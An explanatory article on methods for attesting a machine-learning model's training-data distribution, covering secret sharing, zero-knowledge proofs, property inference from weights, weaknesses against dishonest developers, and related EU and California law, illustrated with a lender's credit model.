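# Attesting to a model's training data distribution and to its training process

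## What a claim about training data says and who has to be convinced

Training-data attestation is a family of methods that let the developer of a machine-learning model give outsiders checkable evidence about the training data without handing it over. The prover, usually the developer, makes a claim about the data, and the verifier checks it. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or a prospective customer. The evidence the prover gives the verifier is called an attestation. Researchers have built such methods from cryptography, secure hardware and statistical tests on finished models, because the simpler options have drawbacks. A written statement from the developer is easy to make, but nobody can check it. Opening the dataset allows a real check, but the data may be private by law or worth a lot of money.

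Suppose a lender uses a credit model to help decide on loan applications. It trained the model on 100,000 records of past borrowers and says that 45 to 55% of those records describe women. It won't show the records, because they contain people's incomes, debts and missed payments, and because a rival would pay well for them. A bank is considering licensing the model, and a financial supervisor wants to know whether the data resemble the people who apply for loans, but neither wants to rely on the lender's word.

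### The property as a number

The lender's statement concerns a distributional property, which is a statistic of a dataset as a whole. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, define it with an indicator function, a rule f that gives 1 for a record with the attribute value in question and 0 for any other record. The property of a dataset D with n records is then the mean of f:

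p(D) = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

If 48,200 of the lender's 100,000 records describe women, p(D) is 0.482 and the claim is true, as it would be for any count from 45,000 to 55,000. Duddu and colleagues also allow a ratio between two groups in place of a share. If the remaining records all describe men, the ratio of women to men is 48,200 / 51,800, or about 0.93, and the range of 45 to 55% becomes about 0.82 to 1.22. Either form works as long as both parties use the same one. The number describes only the file, so it doesn't show whether the file resembles the population it came from.

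Other kinds of data fit the same formula with small changes. One dataset in the same paper consists of hand X-rays, and the property is the share from female patients. The patient's sex is recorded in each image's metadata rather than in the model's input. Another dataset is a graph of citations between computer science papers, and the property is the mean node degree, which is the average number of citation links per paper, so f returns a count instead of 0 or 1. Unlike borrowers' records, graph records also depend on each other, because deleting one paper lowers the degree of every paper linked to it.

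A text corpus needs more care, because the answer depends on the unit. A corpus of 90 French forum posts of 100 words each and 10 English novels of 100,000 words each is 90% French by document but less than 1% French by word. The developer also needs a way to compute f. A corpus seldom has a "language" column, so the developer would run a language-identification program, and the claim can be no more accurate than that program.

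### Four claims that sound like one

A bank that hears the lender's statement will probably take away more than the lender has said. At least four claims are in play:

1. The dataset has the property: 45 to 55% of the records in this file describe women.
2. The lender trained this model on this file by a stated procedure.
3. Nothing else shaped the model.
4. This output, say the refusal of a particular applicant, came from this model.

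The claim about the dataset can be true while the claim about training is false. Suppose the lender keeps two files. One is balanced, with 48,200 women among 100,000 records. The other, which it used to train the credit model, is 80% men. The lender then proves to the bank that the first file is balanced, which is true but irrelevant to the model. The cryptographic method of Duddu and colleagues therefore repeats the training run on the same data that it has just counted.

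The training claim can also be true while leaving out something that shaped the model. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same research group, writes the claim as M ← Train(D, A, T), meaning that the training procedure produces model M from dataset D, architecture A and configuration T, which includes settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Suppose the lender ran this procedure on the balanced file, but started from weights (the numbers a model learns) that it had obtained a year earlier from 400,000 older records, 85% of them about men. The run took place as described, but the older records still influenced the model through the starting weights. Or suppose the lender ran the procedure 200 times with different random seeds and kept the model whose scores best matched a private list of favoured customers. The list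 was never part of D, but it helped decide which model the lender sells. To rule out such cases, the lender would have to prove that nothing else shaped the model, which is much harder than proving a claim about one computation because it covers everything the lender did.

Even if the first three claims hold, the refused applicant sees only a letter. The lender's server may still be running last year's model, because it is cheaper or because nobody updated the server. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the same problem with models sold as an online service, where customers cannot tell which version is answering them and may be getting one that costs less to run than the one they paid for.

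The lender can prove that a refusal came from model M without proving anything about the data used to train M. Balan and colleagues divide the life of a model into six stages: checking the raw data, preparing them, training, evaluation, use, and the later removal of data from the model. Proofs exist for several individual stages. In 2025 they knew of no working system that linked all the stages so that a user could start from one output and verify the model, the training procedure and the dataset behind it.

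### The tools

Methods for proving any of these claims draw on a small stock of tools.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one income in one record gives a completely different string. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than strings, but nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256. A verifier who holds the hash of the lender's file can therefore check whether a file presented later is the same one. But hashing alone does not guarantee secrecy. If the lender hashed only the number of women, the verifier could hash every number from 0 to 100,000 and see which one matched.

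A commitment fixes that problem. One simple way to make one is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Balan and colleagues give the two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the records, and binding, so that the lender cannot later open it to a different set of records. If the lender publishes its commitment before the verifier chooses which statistic to ask about, the lender cannot tailor a file to the question. However, a commitment does not show that the records are real, so the lender could still commit to 100,000 invented borrowers.

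A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince the verifier that a statement about the committed file is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be that the file contains 100,000 records and that between 45,000 and 55,000 of them carry the value "woman". The verifier would not learn that the exact count is 48,200. Such a proof must have three properties. An honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement (completeness), no prover can convince one of a false statement (soundness), and the exchange reveals only that the statement is true (zero-knowledge). Many practical systems guarantee soundness only against a prover with limited computing power. Some proofs require the two parties to exchange messages. Non-interactive proofs suit the lender better because it can send one file to the bank, the supervisor and anyone else who asks. The difficulty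 is the computing power needed to produce the proof. Counting women is a small computation, but training a neural network takes a vast number of arithmetic steps, and the proof has to cover them all.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from private inputs without showing the inputs to each other. One common technique is secret sharing. For each record, the lender writes down a 1 or a 0 and splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to it modulo, say, 1,000,000. A 1 might become 731,204 and 268,797, which add up to 1,000,001, or 1 modulo 1,000,000. The lender sends the first number to one server and the second to another. Each server adds up its 100,000 numbers, and the two totals add up to 48,200 modulo 1,000,000. Neither server has learned anything about any borrower. A further joint step can compare the total with the permitted range and reveal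 only whether it falls inside. The records stay private only if the two servers don't pool the individual numbers they hold. Cryptographers also distinguish semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it, from malicious ones, who break the protocol when it helps them. Protecting against malicious parties takes considerably more computation and communication.

Trusted execution environments replace much of the mathematics with hardware. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to read or alter. It can also perform remote attestation: it hashes the code it has loaded and signs that hash, together with data the code has produced, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Only the holder of the key can make such a signature, but anybody can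 check it. The lender would run a counting program inside this area, and the bank would check the signature, look up the hash and confirm that the code with that hash counts women. This is faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the bank has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. Developers publish a short description called a model card with a model, and readers usually have to take it on trust. Duddu and colleagues use signatures like these to make model cards checkable.

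### What an attestation has to achieve

Duddu and colleagues set four requirements for attesting a distributional property. The first is confidentiality, which means that the verifier learns nothing about the lender's records beyond the answer. The second is effectiveness, which means that the method makes acceptably few mistakes in either direction. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of true claims that it rejects. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, one in twenty lenders with an unbalanced file would pass. The third requirement is robustness, which means that the method stays effective when the prover cheats. Robustness concerns only false acceptances, because a lender would cheat only to pass. The fourth is efficiency, which means that the method is efficient enough in computing time and in the amount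 of data that the parties exchange.

Handing the file to the verifier fails on confidentiality, and also on robustness, since a dishonest lender can hand over a different file. Meeting all four requirements at once is difficult, and the available methods differ mainly in which one they fail to meet.

How strict each requirement has to be depends on who the verifier is. Duddu and colleagues assume a curious but honest regulator or buyer, to whom the lender gives access to the model's weights while keeping the data secret. That is reasonable for the bank, which would get the weights anyway if it bought the model, but not for a refused applicant, a journalist or a competing lender, because no company would give them its weights. These verifiers need a method that also keeps the model secret, and preferably one whose evidence the lender can produce once and publish.

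The idea of proving a property without exposing the thing that has it comes from computer security. In 2004, *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, by Sadeghi and Stüble, criticised how a new generation of computers would prove their trustworthiness to outsiders. On start-up, each computer would hash its firmware, boot loader and operating system in turn and store the results in a tamper-resistant chip, which could sign them for a remote party. The remote party would then know exactly which software the machine ran. Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out that a content provider could use this to turn away every machine with Linux on it, and that an attacker would learn which weaknesses to try. Even a routine security patch would change the hashes and could lock users out of data tied to the old configuration. They argued that an attestation should leave out the configuration, in which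 the remote party has little interest, and cover the properties it wants to know about, such as whether the machine strictly separates one process from another or has built-in measures that conform to privacy law.

They admitted that working out the properties of a real configuration was difficult, if not impossible, in practice, and suggested that trusted third parties could certify which configurations had which properties. The properties of a dataset are easier to work out than those of a computer. Experts can disagree about whether an operating system is secure, but the number of rows marked "woman" can simply be counted. Counting can't show that the finished model was trained on those rows, and most of the work on training data goes into establishing that link.

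### What the law asks for

Duddu and colleagues cited draft laws as motivation for their work, and remarked that the drafts did not specify any technical way to verify compliance. One of those drafts has since become the European Union's AI Act, which still does not specify one.

Article 10(3) is the provision closest to the lender's claim. It covers high-risk AI systems, and the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires that their training, validation and testing data be relevant and sufficiently representative and have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It gives no figures, so somebody has to turn "appropriate" into a range such as 45 to 55% before any attestation can test it. The article also lets a provider meet the standard with a combination of datasets. If one file has 60,000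 records with 30% women and another has 40,000 with 75% women, the combined share is 48%, so an attestation about either file alone could understate or overstate the share of women.

This duty is not yet in force. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers would follow were late. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Under the amended Article 113, the obligations start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), which include credit scoring (SAIG, timeline of the Act's deadlines). For high-risk systems under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws,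 they start in August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

A lender can prove a group's share of its data only if the records state who belongs to that group. EU law treats sex as ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin belongs to the special categories that companies may not normally process. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. The same amendment extended this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

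Article 53(1)(d) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and would not cover a lender with a model built only for credit. These providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content (European Commission, *Article 53*). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives the summary's purpose as transparency and the exercise of rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Providers must use the Commission's template, in which they state the size of each type of content within broad ranges, describe their data sources and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, with a lighter rule for small firms (European Commission, *General FAQ*). That list is a rough claim about the data's distribution, supported only by the provider's own statement.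 The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 is similar. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post documentation on their own websites. The documentation includes a high-level summary of the training datasets, such as their sources or owners, the number of data points, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

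A written statement or written documentation is enough for each of these provisions, and none requires technical proof. Article 53(5) of the AI Act mentions "verifiable documentation" and empowers the Commission to set measurement methods for it, but it singles out the computing power and energy that went into a model, not the composition of the data.

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on access instead. Article 74(12), on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, gives supervising authorities full access to a provider's training, validation and testing data where their task makes it necessary. Under Article 74(6), the authority for a regulated lender is normally its financial supervisor. Once the high-risk rules apply, the supervisor in the example could ask for the 100,000 records and count the women. The article gives no such right to the bank, the investor or the refused applicant,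 and an attestation would add most for them. It would also be useful to the supervisor, which can count the rows in the file it receives but still has to find out whether the lender trained the model on that file.

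## Inferring the training distribution from the model's weights

A supervisor who has counted the women in the lender's file can also examine the model. Training leaves traces of the data in the weights, so a model trained mostly on men's records differs slightly from one trained on a balanced file. Security researchers first studied these traces as a leak. In a property inference attack, an attacker who has a model but not its training data tries to infer a statistic of that data. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) gives the example of a loan-scoring model that reveals the racial make-up of a financial company's past customers. The company would see that as a loss of confidential information, but if it has made a claim about those customers, a bank can use the same technique to check the claim.

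Suri and Evans define the attack as a game. The trainer tosses a coin to choose between two distributions, say one with 50% women and one with 20%. It draws a training set from the chosen distribution, trains a model on it, and gives the model to the attacker. The attacker knows both distributions and has to say which one the trainer used. A blind guess is right half the time, and the model leaks the property to the extent that the attacker can do better.

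Duddu and colleagues point out that the bank's task is harder than the attacker's in two respects. The attacker chooses between two known candidates, while the bank has to distinguish the required share from every other share. A lender with an unbalanced file also has a reason to tamper with the result. But the bank gets better access. It is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can inspect the weights (white-box access), because the victim wouldn't hand them over. The lender does so because it wants the check to succeed. Since weights can also reveal other things, such as whether a particular person was in the data, the lender has to trust the bank to run only the agreed test.

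### How the bank builds its test

The bank needs its own records of borrowers from the same population as the lender's. It samples many datasets from these records, with the share of women ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. It trains a shadow model, which is a model of the same kind as the lender's, on each dataset. Because the bank knows the share of women in each shadow model's training data, it can train another network, the attestation classifier, to predict from a shadow model's weights whether that data had the required share. After testing the classifier on shadow models not used to train it, the bank applies it to the lender's model.

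The classifier needs a special design because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the predictions. A first layer of 32 neurons can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, and an ordinary classifier would treat each as a different model. Duddu and colleagues use an architecture called DeepSets, which applies the same function to each neuron's weights and adds up the results, so the order makes no difference. They use only the first layer's weights, citing Suri and Evans for the finding that these reflect the training distribution better than later layers do.

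These steps take little computing time for small models. Training 1,000 shadow models on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, took between 50 minutes and three hours, depending on the dataset. Training ten attestation classifiers took between 6 and 200 minutes. The bank can reuse a classifier for other lenders that make the same claim, but it would presumably need new shadow models for a network with a different architecture.

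### How often the test is right

Duddu and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. BONEAGE uses the hand X-rays mentioned earlier, and ARXIV uses the citation graph. CENSUS-S and CENSUS-R use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The property is the share of women in CENSUS-S and the share of white people in CENSUS-R. CENSUS-S is the closest of the four to the lender's case, since it has rows of personal data, a column for sex and a financial prediction.

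Recognising an exact share proved too hard for some targets. A classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen model that meets the requirement above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. For CENSUS-S at exactly 50% women, the AUC was 0.55. Duddu and colleagues therefore widened most targets to include neighbouring values, so that 40, 50 and 60% all counted as a match for 50%. This raised the AUC to 0.65.

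The table gives the share of true claims that the classifier accepted when they allowed it to accept 5% of false ones.

| Task | Property | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARXIV | Mean links per paper | 1.00 (9–10) | 0.78 (12–14) | 1.00 (16–17) |
| BONEAGE | Share of female patients | 0.96 (20–30%) | 0.53 (40–60%) | 0.95 (70–80%) |
| CENSUS-S | Share of women | 1.00 (0%) | 0.13 (40–60%) | 1.00 (100%) |
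| CENSUS-R | Share of white people | 1.00 (0%) | 0.10 (40–60%) | 1.00 (100%) |

Some results away from the exact middle were worse. On ARXIV, the test accepted only 24% of true claims for 10 to 12 links. On CENSUS-R, it accepted 5% for 60 to 80% white, which makes it useless there because it also accepts 5% of false claims.

The lender claims 45 to 55% women, a narrower range inside the weak middle window of CENSUS-S. Suppose 200 lenders make this claim and half of them are telling the truth. At the CENSUS-S rates, 13 of the 100 honest lenders pass, and so do 5 of the 100 others. A pass should raise the bank's confidence in a lender from 50% to about 72%. A fail lowers it only to 48%, and 87 honest lenders would have to explain a failed test. The bank could instead set the classifier to reject only 5% of true claims, but it would then accept 77% of false ones.

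The method does much better with a claim of complete absence, which developers sometimes want to prove. If the lender said that its data contained no women, a pass would raise the bank's confidence from 50% to about 95%. But the nearest alternative tested in these experiments was a proportion of 10%, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would detect a few stray records.

### Why the middle is hard

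Suri and Evans saw the same pattern in their census experiments and suggest that detecting whether a group is present at all is much easier than measuring its share. Sex is one of the inputs to the census models. If every record has the same value in that column, a model can learn nothing from it, which directly affects the weights. At 40% and at 50% women, the column varies in both datasets, and the two models learn much the same thing from it. With photographs of faces, where sex is not a separate input, even the extremes were hard to recognise. Middle shares are also harder to recognise because the classifier has to tell 40 to 60% from both 30% and 70%, while it only has to tell a share at the end of the scale from shares on one side.

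How well could anyone do in principle? Suri and Evans imagine an attacker who can recover all n training records from the model. If the two candidate shares are a and b, with a the smaller, the attacker's accuracy in the game is at most

½ + ½ · min{ √(1 − (a/b)ⁿ), √(1 − ((1−b)/(1−a))ⁿ) }

The proof starts from the standard result that the best possible test is right with probability ½ plus half the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. One record can favour the distribution with more women by a factor of at most b/a, and the other by at most (1−a)/(1−b). The evidence from n independent records adds up, which limits how far apart the two distributions can be. This limit matters for small n, but it is practically 1 for a file of 100,000 records and shares of 50% and 20%. The lender's data would therefore easily show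 which distribution it came from. The inference is difficult because the attacks recover so little of that information from the model.

To measure this, Suri and Evans turn the formula round. They take the accuracy ω that an attack achieved and calculate the number of records that would give the same value:

n_leaked = log(4ω(1−ω)) / log(max{ a/b, (1−b)/(1−a) })

The median was 0.2 records for the share of women in the census data, 6.2 for the X-rays and 30.6 for the citation graph. These numbers are useful for comparing attacks but shouldn't be taken literally, because the bound is loose. By the formula, telling a 50% share of women from a 52% share with 95% accuracy corresponds to 42 records. Someone who drew 42 records and counted the women would be right only about 55% of the time, and would need about 6,800 records to reach 95%.

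Suri and Evans also trained classifiers to estimate the share directly. For the X-rays, the mean squared error was 0.001, a typical error of about 3 percentage points. For the share of women in the census data, it was 0.053, or about 23 points, and most of the estimates fell between 20 and 60% whatever the true share was. The lender's second file, with 80% men, could therefore easily produce the same estimate as the balanced one. They don't know why the X-ray models leak so much more. Before asking the lender for anything, the bank can use its own shadow models to check whether the property is detectable in the weights.

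Even that trial run can be too optimistic. An earlier attack by Ganju and colleagues distinguished models trained on census data with 38% women from models trained on data with 65% women, with 97% accuracy. Suri and Evans reproduced the result, but accuracy fell to 62% when they made sure that the attacker and victim shared no records and that the datasets matched in size and in the proportion of high earners. The original classifier had probably relied on some difference between the datasets other than the proportion of women. The bank could make the same mistake if its customers differ from the lender's in age or income, because the method assumes that both parties draw their data from the same population.

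### When the prover cheats

The acceptance rates in the table are for honest provers. Duddu and colleagues also tested a dishonest prover, which makes small changes to the weights so that the classifier mistakes the model for one with the required property. These changes barely affect the model's accuracy, but they raised the false acceptance rate to 1.00 in many settings, including every one on ARXIV. As a defence, the researchers added manipulated models to the classifier's training data (adversarial training). This made false acceptances much rarer, and the researchers concluded that the method was robust.

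Their table supports this conclusion for ARXIV and for all but one of the BONEAGE windows, but not for the census tasks. They count a false acceptance rate of 5% or more as a failure, and with the defence in place the rate is still that high in 17 of the 38 windows. Sixteen of those are among the 18 census windows between the extremes. In the window for 70 to 90% white people, the defence raised the false acceptance rate from 10% to 19%.

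For 40 to 60% women, the window that matters to the lender, 22% of the manipulated models passed. The retrained classifier accepts 14% of honest models in that window when set to a false acceptance rate of 5%. If both figures come from the same setting, a cheating lender is more likely to pass than an honest one. Adversarial training also offers no assurance against kinds of manipulation the bank hasn't thought of. Duddu and colleagues don't recommend relying on the classifier alone, and they combine it with a cryptographic check.

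### Auditing a lender that won't cooperate

A journalist investigating the lender won't get the model's weights. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) presents a test for auditors who can only see the model's answers to inputs they choose. They must also know the learning algorithm and have data from the population on which the lender should have trained.

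The test relies on overfitting, the tendency of models to be more accurate on cases close to those they trained on. The auditor trains a model on balanced data and compares it with the lender's. If the lender's data had too few women, its model should be more accurate than the auditor's on men and less accurate on women. These differences can cancel out in the overall accuracy, so the auditor looks at the two groups separately. The auditor uses a simple classifier to try to tell the two models apart by their accuracy, and measures how much better the classifier does on one group than on the other. Some gap will appear by chance, so the auditor repeats the procedure with pairs of models that were both trained on balanced data to see how large that gap can be.

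Juarez and colleagues report an AUC of 80 to 100% for detecting that a group was underrepresented. The journalist could use this test to challenge the lender's claim, but the lender couldn't use it to prove the claim, because the test assumes that the data are balanced, and a lack of evidence against that assumption doesn't show that it is true. A model that hardly overfits might pass even if its data were very unbalanced. Duddu and colleagues consider the test neither effective nor robust enough for attestation.

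### What carries over to language models

Training 1,000 large language models to check a claim about one is impractical, so researchers have looked for evidence that requires less computation. One source is the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which takes a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore reflects how common each pair was in the sample. For example, "t" and "h" would merge early in a sample of English text, and runs of spaces might merge early in a sample of computer code.

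*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) infers the mixture of text a tokenizer was trained on from its list of merges. The attack recovered the proportions precisely for tokenizers with known mixtures. For the tokenizers of commercial models, it estimated 39% non-English text for GPT-4o, 47% for Mistral NeMo, and about 60% code for GPT-3.5 and Claude.

These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer. A developer can train the model on a different mixture, or reuse another developer's tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, extends GPT-3.5's, so part of its merge list reflects another company's choice of text.

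When a developer fine-tunes an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset, the text that the model produces can be surprisingly good evidence of that dataset's distribution. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, with 30, 50 or 70% female patients. They prompted each model to begin a medical consultation, collected 2,000 texts for each of three prompts and had GPT-4o label the patient's sex. They then used the share of female patients in these texts to estimate the share in the training data. For Llama 3 models trained on the whole conversation, the average error was between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points, which would be precise enough to check a claim that 45 to 55% of the patients were female.

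The estimates were much less accurate when Huang and colleagues trained the models only on the doctors' answers. For datasets with 30% women, the Llama 3 estimates were off by 24 points. Before fine-tuning, 63% of the patients the same model generated were women, and training on the answers alone had less effect on how it wrote the patients' part. A verifier would have attributed traces of the earlier training to the new dataset. Huang and colleagues reduced the error to between 7 and 11 points by using about 40 shadow models and comparing word frequencies, such as how often "ovaries" appeared. But this requires knowing which model the developer started from. When they tested a Llama 1 model with shadow models based on Llama 3, the error was about 20 points at both 30% and 70% women.

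The developer can also change the evidence. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, the same researchers (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way for companies to keep such statistics secret. They trained fine-tuned models further, rewarding them for including a chosen share of women in their output, in this case 50%. For models trained on whole conversations, estimates based on the generated text then came within about 4 points of 50% on average, whether the true share was 30, 50 or 70%. The models' answers were as good as before. A developer with unbalanced data could use the same technique to pass an attestation, and the researchers warn that it could hide demographic bias in training data. Estimates based on word frequencies and shadow models were harder to distort. Their average error rose only from 3 points to between 7 and 8, compared with 13 for always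 guessing 50%.

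## Computing the distribution on data the verifier cannot see

A test on the weights works badly for a claim like 45 to 55% women, because the bank has to infer the proportion from faint traces of the records. Counting the records would settle the claim, and this can be done without revealing them. In Duddu and colleagues' method, the lender secret-shares its data between two servers run by different companies. The servers jointly count the women and check that the count falls within the required range, a step called DistCheck. They then retrain the model on the same shares. The bank receives only the result of the check and the retrained model.

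### Counting with shares

As an example of the secret sharing, suppose three records describe a woman, a man and another woman, so the attribute values are 1, 0 and 1. All sums are modulo 16. The lender picks the first share of each value at random, then computes the second so that the two shares add up to the value.

| Record | Attribute | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
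| 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Sum modulo 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Server 1 adds 5, 9 and 3 to get 17, which is 1 modulo 16. Server 2 adds 12, 7 and 14 to get 33, which is also 1 modulo 16. The two results add up to 2, the number of women. Server 1 learns nothing from the 5, because the lender was just as likely to pick 5 for a man and would then have sent Server 2 an 11 instead of a 12. The modulus has to be larger than the largest possible count, because a count of 16 women would come out as 0 modulo 16.

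The joint comparison with the required range then produces a single bit, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This bit also comes out in two shares, which the servers send to the bank to combine.

It would be simpler for the lender and the bank to do the computing themselves, but with a protocol that assumes both parties follow the rules, the lender could cheat at the last step. Suppose the bank gets the result by comparing the two shares of the bit, with equal shares meaning 0 (fail) and different shares meaning 1 (pass). The lender's file is 80% men, so the true result is 0, and each party holds a 1. The lender knows its own data and the required range, so it knows that it has failed. It reports a 0 instead of its 1, and the bank reads a pass. The lender doesn't need to know the bank's share, because flipping either share flips the result.

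Protocols that protect against such cheating exist, but Duddu and colleagues considered them too resource-intensive for a check that includes training. If two outside servers run the computation, the lender takes no part in it after handing over its shares.

### Tying the count to the model

The servers train on the same shares they counted, to keep the lender from swapping files after the count. The lender also sends them shares of the model's initial weights, and the servers train the model in CrypTen, a framework for machine learning on secret-shared data.

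Training is far more expensive than counting because it consists largely of multiplications. If the servers hold a number x as x₁ + x₂ and a number y as y₁ + y₂, the product is

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

Server 1 can compute x₁y₁ alone, but only Server 1 has x₁ and only Server 2 has y₂, so they have to exchange disguised values to compute x₁y₂. They do this for every multiplication, for every record, in every pass over the data.

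Duddu and colleagues measured data transfer and running time on the X-ray task and the two census tasks, averaging over 20 runs. DistCheck moved about 0.01 GB between the servers. Retraining moved between 229 and 1,438 GB, at least 20,000 times as much, and took 18 to 35 minutes. The measurements exclude the citation graph because the software that CrypTen needs for training on graphs didn't exist.

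These networks are tiny. The census models have hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and the X-ray model is a three-layer network that takes image features from a larger, pretrained network. Judging by the time the researchers needed to train 1,000 shadow models, ordinary training takes about 3 seconds for a census model and 10 for an X-ray model, although the hardware may have differed. The secure runs also depended on a fast connection. One moved 874 GB in 1,081 seconds, or about 6.5 gigabits per second. Moving 1,438 GB between two companies over a 1-gigabit-per-second line would take more than three hours.

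Counting the women in the lender's records therefore takes very little work. Nearly all the work goes into showing that the model was trained on the records the servers counted. The researchers think the method is hard to use in practice with many provers, and at the time they saw no efficient way to replace the retraining with a zero-knowledge proof.

### How far zero error holds

Duddu and colleagues state that cryptographic attestation has false acceptance and false rejection rates of zero. The count is exact, and a share of 48.2% is no harder to check than one of 0%, which is a big improvement on the weight-based test. But an exact count is not enough to guarantee zero error for the whole procedure.

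The protocol needs honest servers because either one can flip its share of the result, just as the lender could. The server wouldn't know whether it was turning a fail into a pass or the reverse, but the lender knows and could tell it. One corrupt server is therefore enough to cause a false acceptance, while revealing the borrowers' records takes both. The researchers argue that data-protection law forbids the two companies running the servers to pool their shares, and that neither has an incentive to cheat. That law protects the borrowers more than it protects the bank, and the incentive argument is weaker if the lender chooses and pays the companies.

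The file can also contain misleading values. As described, DistCheck only performs additions and a comparison, so it doesn't ensure that each entry is 0 or 1. A lender with 20,000 women among its 100,000 records could enter 2.4 for each woman and 0 for each man, and the servers would compute a total of 48,000. A neural network can learn from 2.4 about as well as from 1, so this wouldn't make the model worse. The servers could prevent this by checking every entry, which would take some extra work.

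Such a check doesn't help with the X-rays, because the patient's sex is not an input to the model. A hospital could label any image "female", and the retrained model would be the same. A lender that leaves sex out of its model's inputs could do the same. In both cases, retraining can confirm which records the model was trained on, but not the sex labels that the servers counted.

The lender could also cheat with the starting weights, since it supplies them in secret-shared form. It could submit weights already trained on the unbalanced file and ask for one short pass over the balanced one. The bank could prevent this by requiring starting weights generated from a published random seed.

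Even if the servers and the lender are honest, the retrained model has to match the one the lender is selling. Duddu and colleagues assume that the two are "perfectly equivalent" once the lender has shared its training settings. They suggest checking this by sending arbitrary inputs to both models and confirming that the outputs are equal. They report no measurements of how closely the outputs agree.

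Exact agreement seems unlikely. Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, but shares are whole numbers, so the servers must store each value in fixed-point form, multiplied by some scale and rounded. With a scale of 100, 1.50 becomes 150 and 0.25 becomes 25. Their product is 3,750, and the servers must drop two digits to return to the original scale. In many two-party protocols, each server drops the digits from its own share. If the shares of 3,750 are 2,150 and 1,600, the servers get 21 and 16, or 0.37. If the shares are 2,190 and 1,560, they get 21 and 15, or 0.36. The result depends on the random split, so even a lender that trained in fixed-point arithmetic might not get the same weights.

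Real systems keep many more digits, but the differences can still grow over many updates. With the census settings of 100 passes and batches of 64, training on a file of 100,000 records takes more than 150,000 updates to the weights. If the bank insists on equal outputs, it will probably reject honest lenders. If it allows small differences, it has to choose a threshold, and two models trained on different shares of women can give very similar outputs. Before choosing, the bank could use its own data to measure how much outputs differ between repeated runs of the same training, and between models trained on different shares of women. Until somebody measures this, the error rate of this step is unknown.

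The bank could avoid the problem by using the retrained model, which it receives anyway, and discarding the lender's. Duddu and colleagues rely on this idea when they consider a lender that gives the servers a different file from the one it trained on. They see no harm in the substitution, because if the substitute file meets the requirement, the bank still gets a model trained on suitable data. That is true for a buyer that uses the retrained model, but it doesn't help a supervisor examining a model already in use, unless the lender agrees to switch to the retrained one.

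### Combining the two tests

The weight-based test takes little computation but is error-prone, while the cryptographic test takes a lot, so Duddu and colleagues propose a hybrid that uses the weight-based test on everybody and the cryptographic test on some. The hybrid comes in two forms.

In the first, the bank sets its classifier to accept 5% of false claims. Lenders that pass need no further test, and lenders that fail can appeal to the cryptographic test. A lender with an unbalanced file has no reason to appeal, because the count would reveal the imbalance. If every honest lender that fails appeals, the false rejection rate drops to zero.

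How much this saves depends on the claim. For a claim that a dataset contains no women, the classifier accepts every honest prover in the census experiments, so nobody has to appeal. For a claim of 40 to 60% women, the version hardened against tampering accepts only 14% of honest provers. Of 100 honest lenders, 86 would then need the cryptographic test, which takes 18 to 35 minutes per lender, or 26 to 50 hours of computing in total. The appeal does not reduce false acceptances. Five in 100 lenders with unbalanced files are still accepted, as are the 22% of manipulated models that passed the hardened classifier for the 40 to 60% range.

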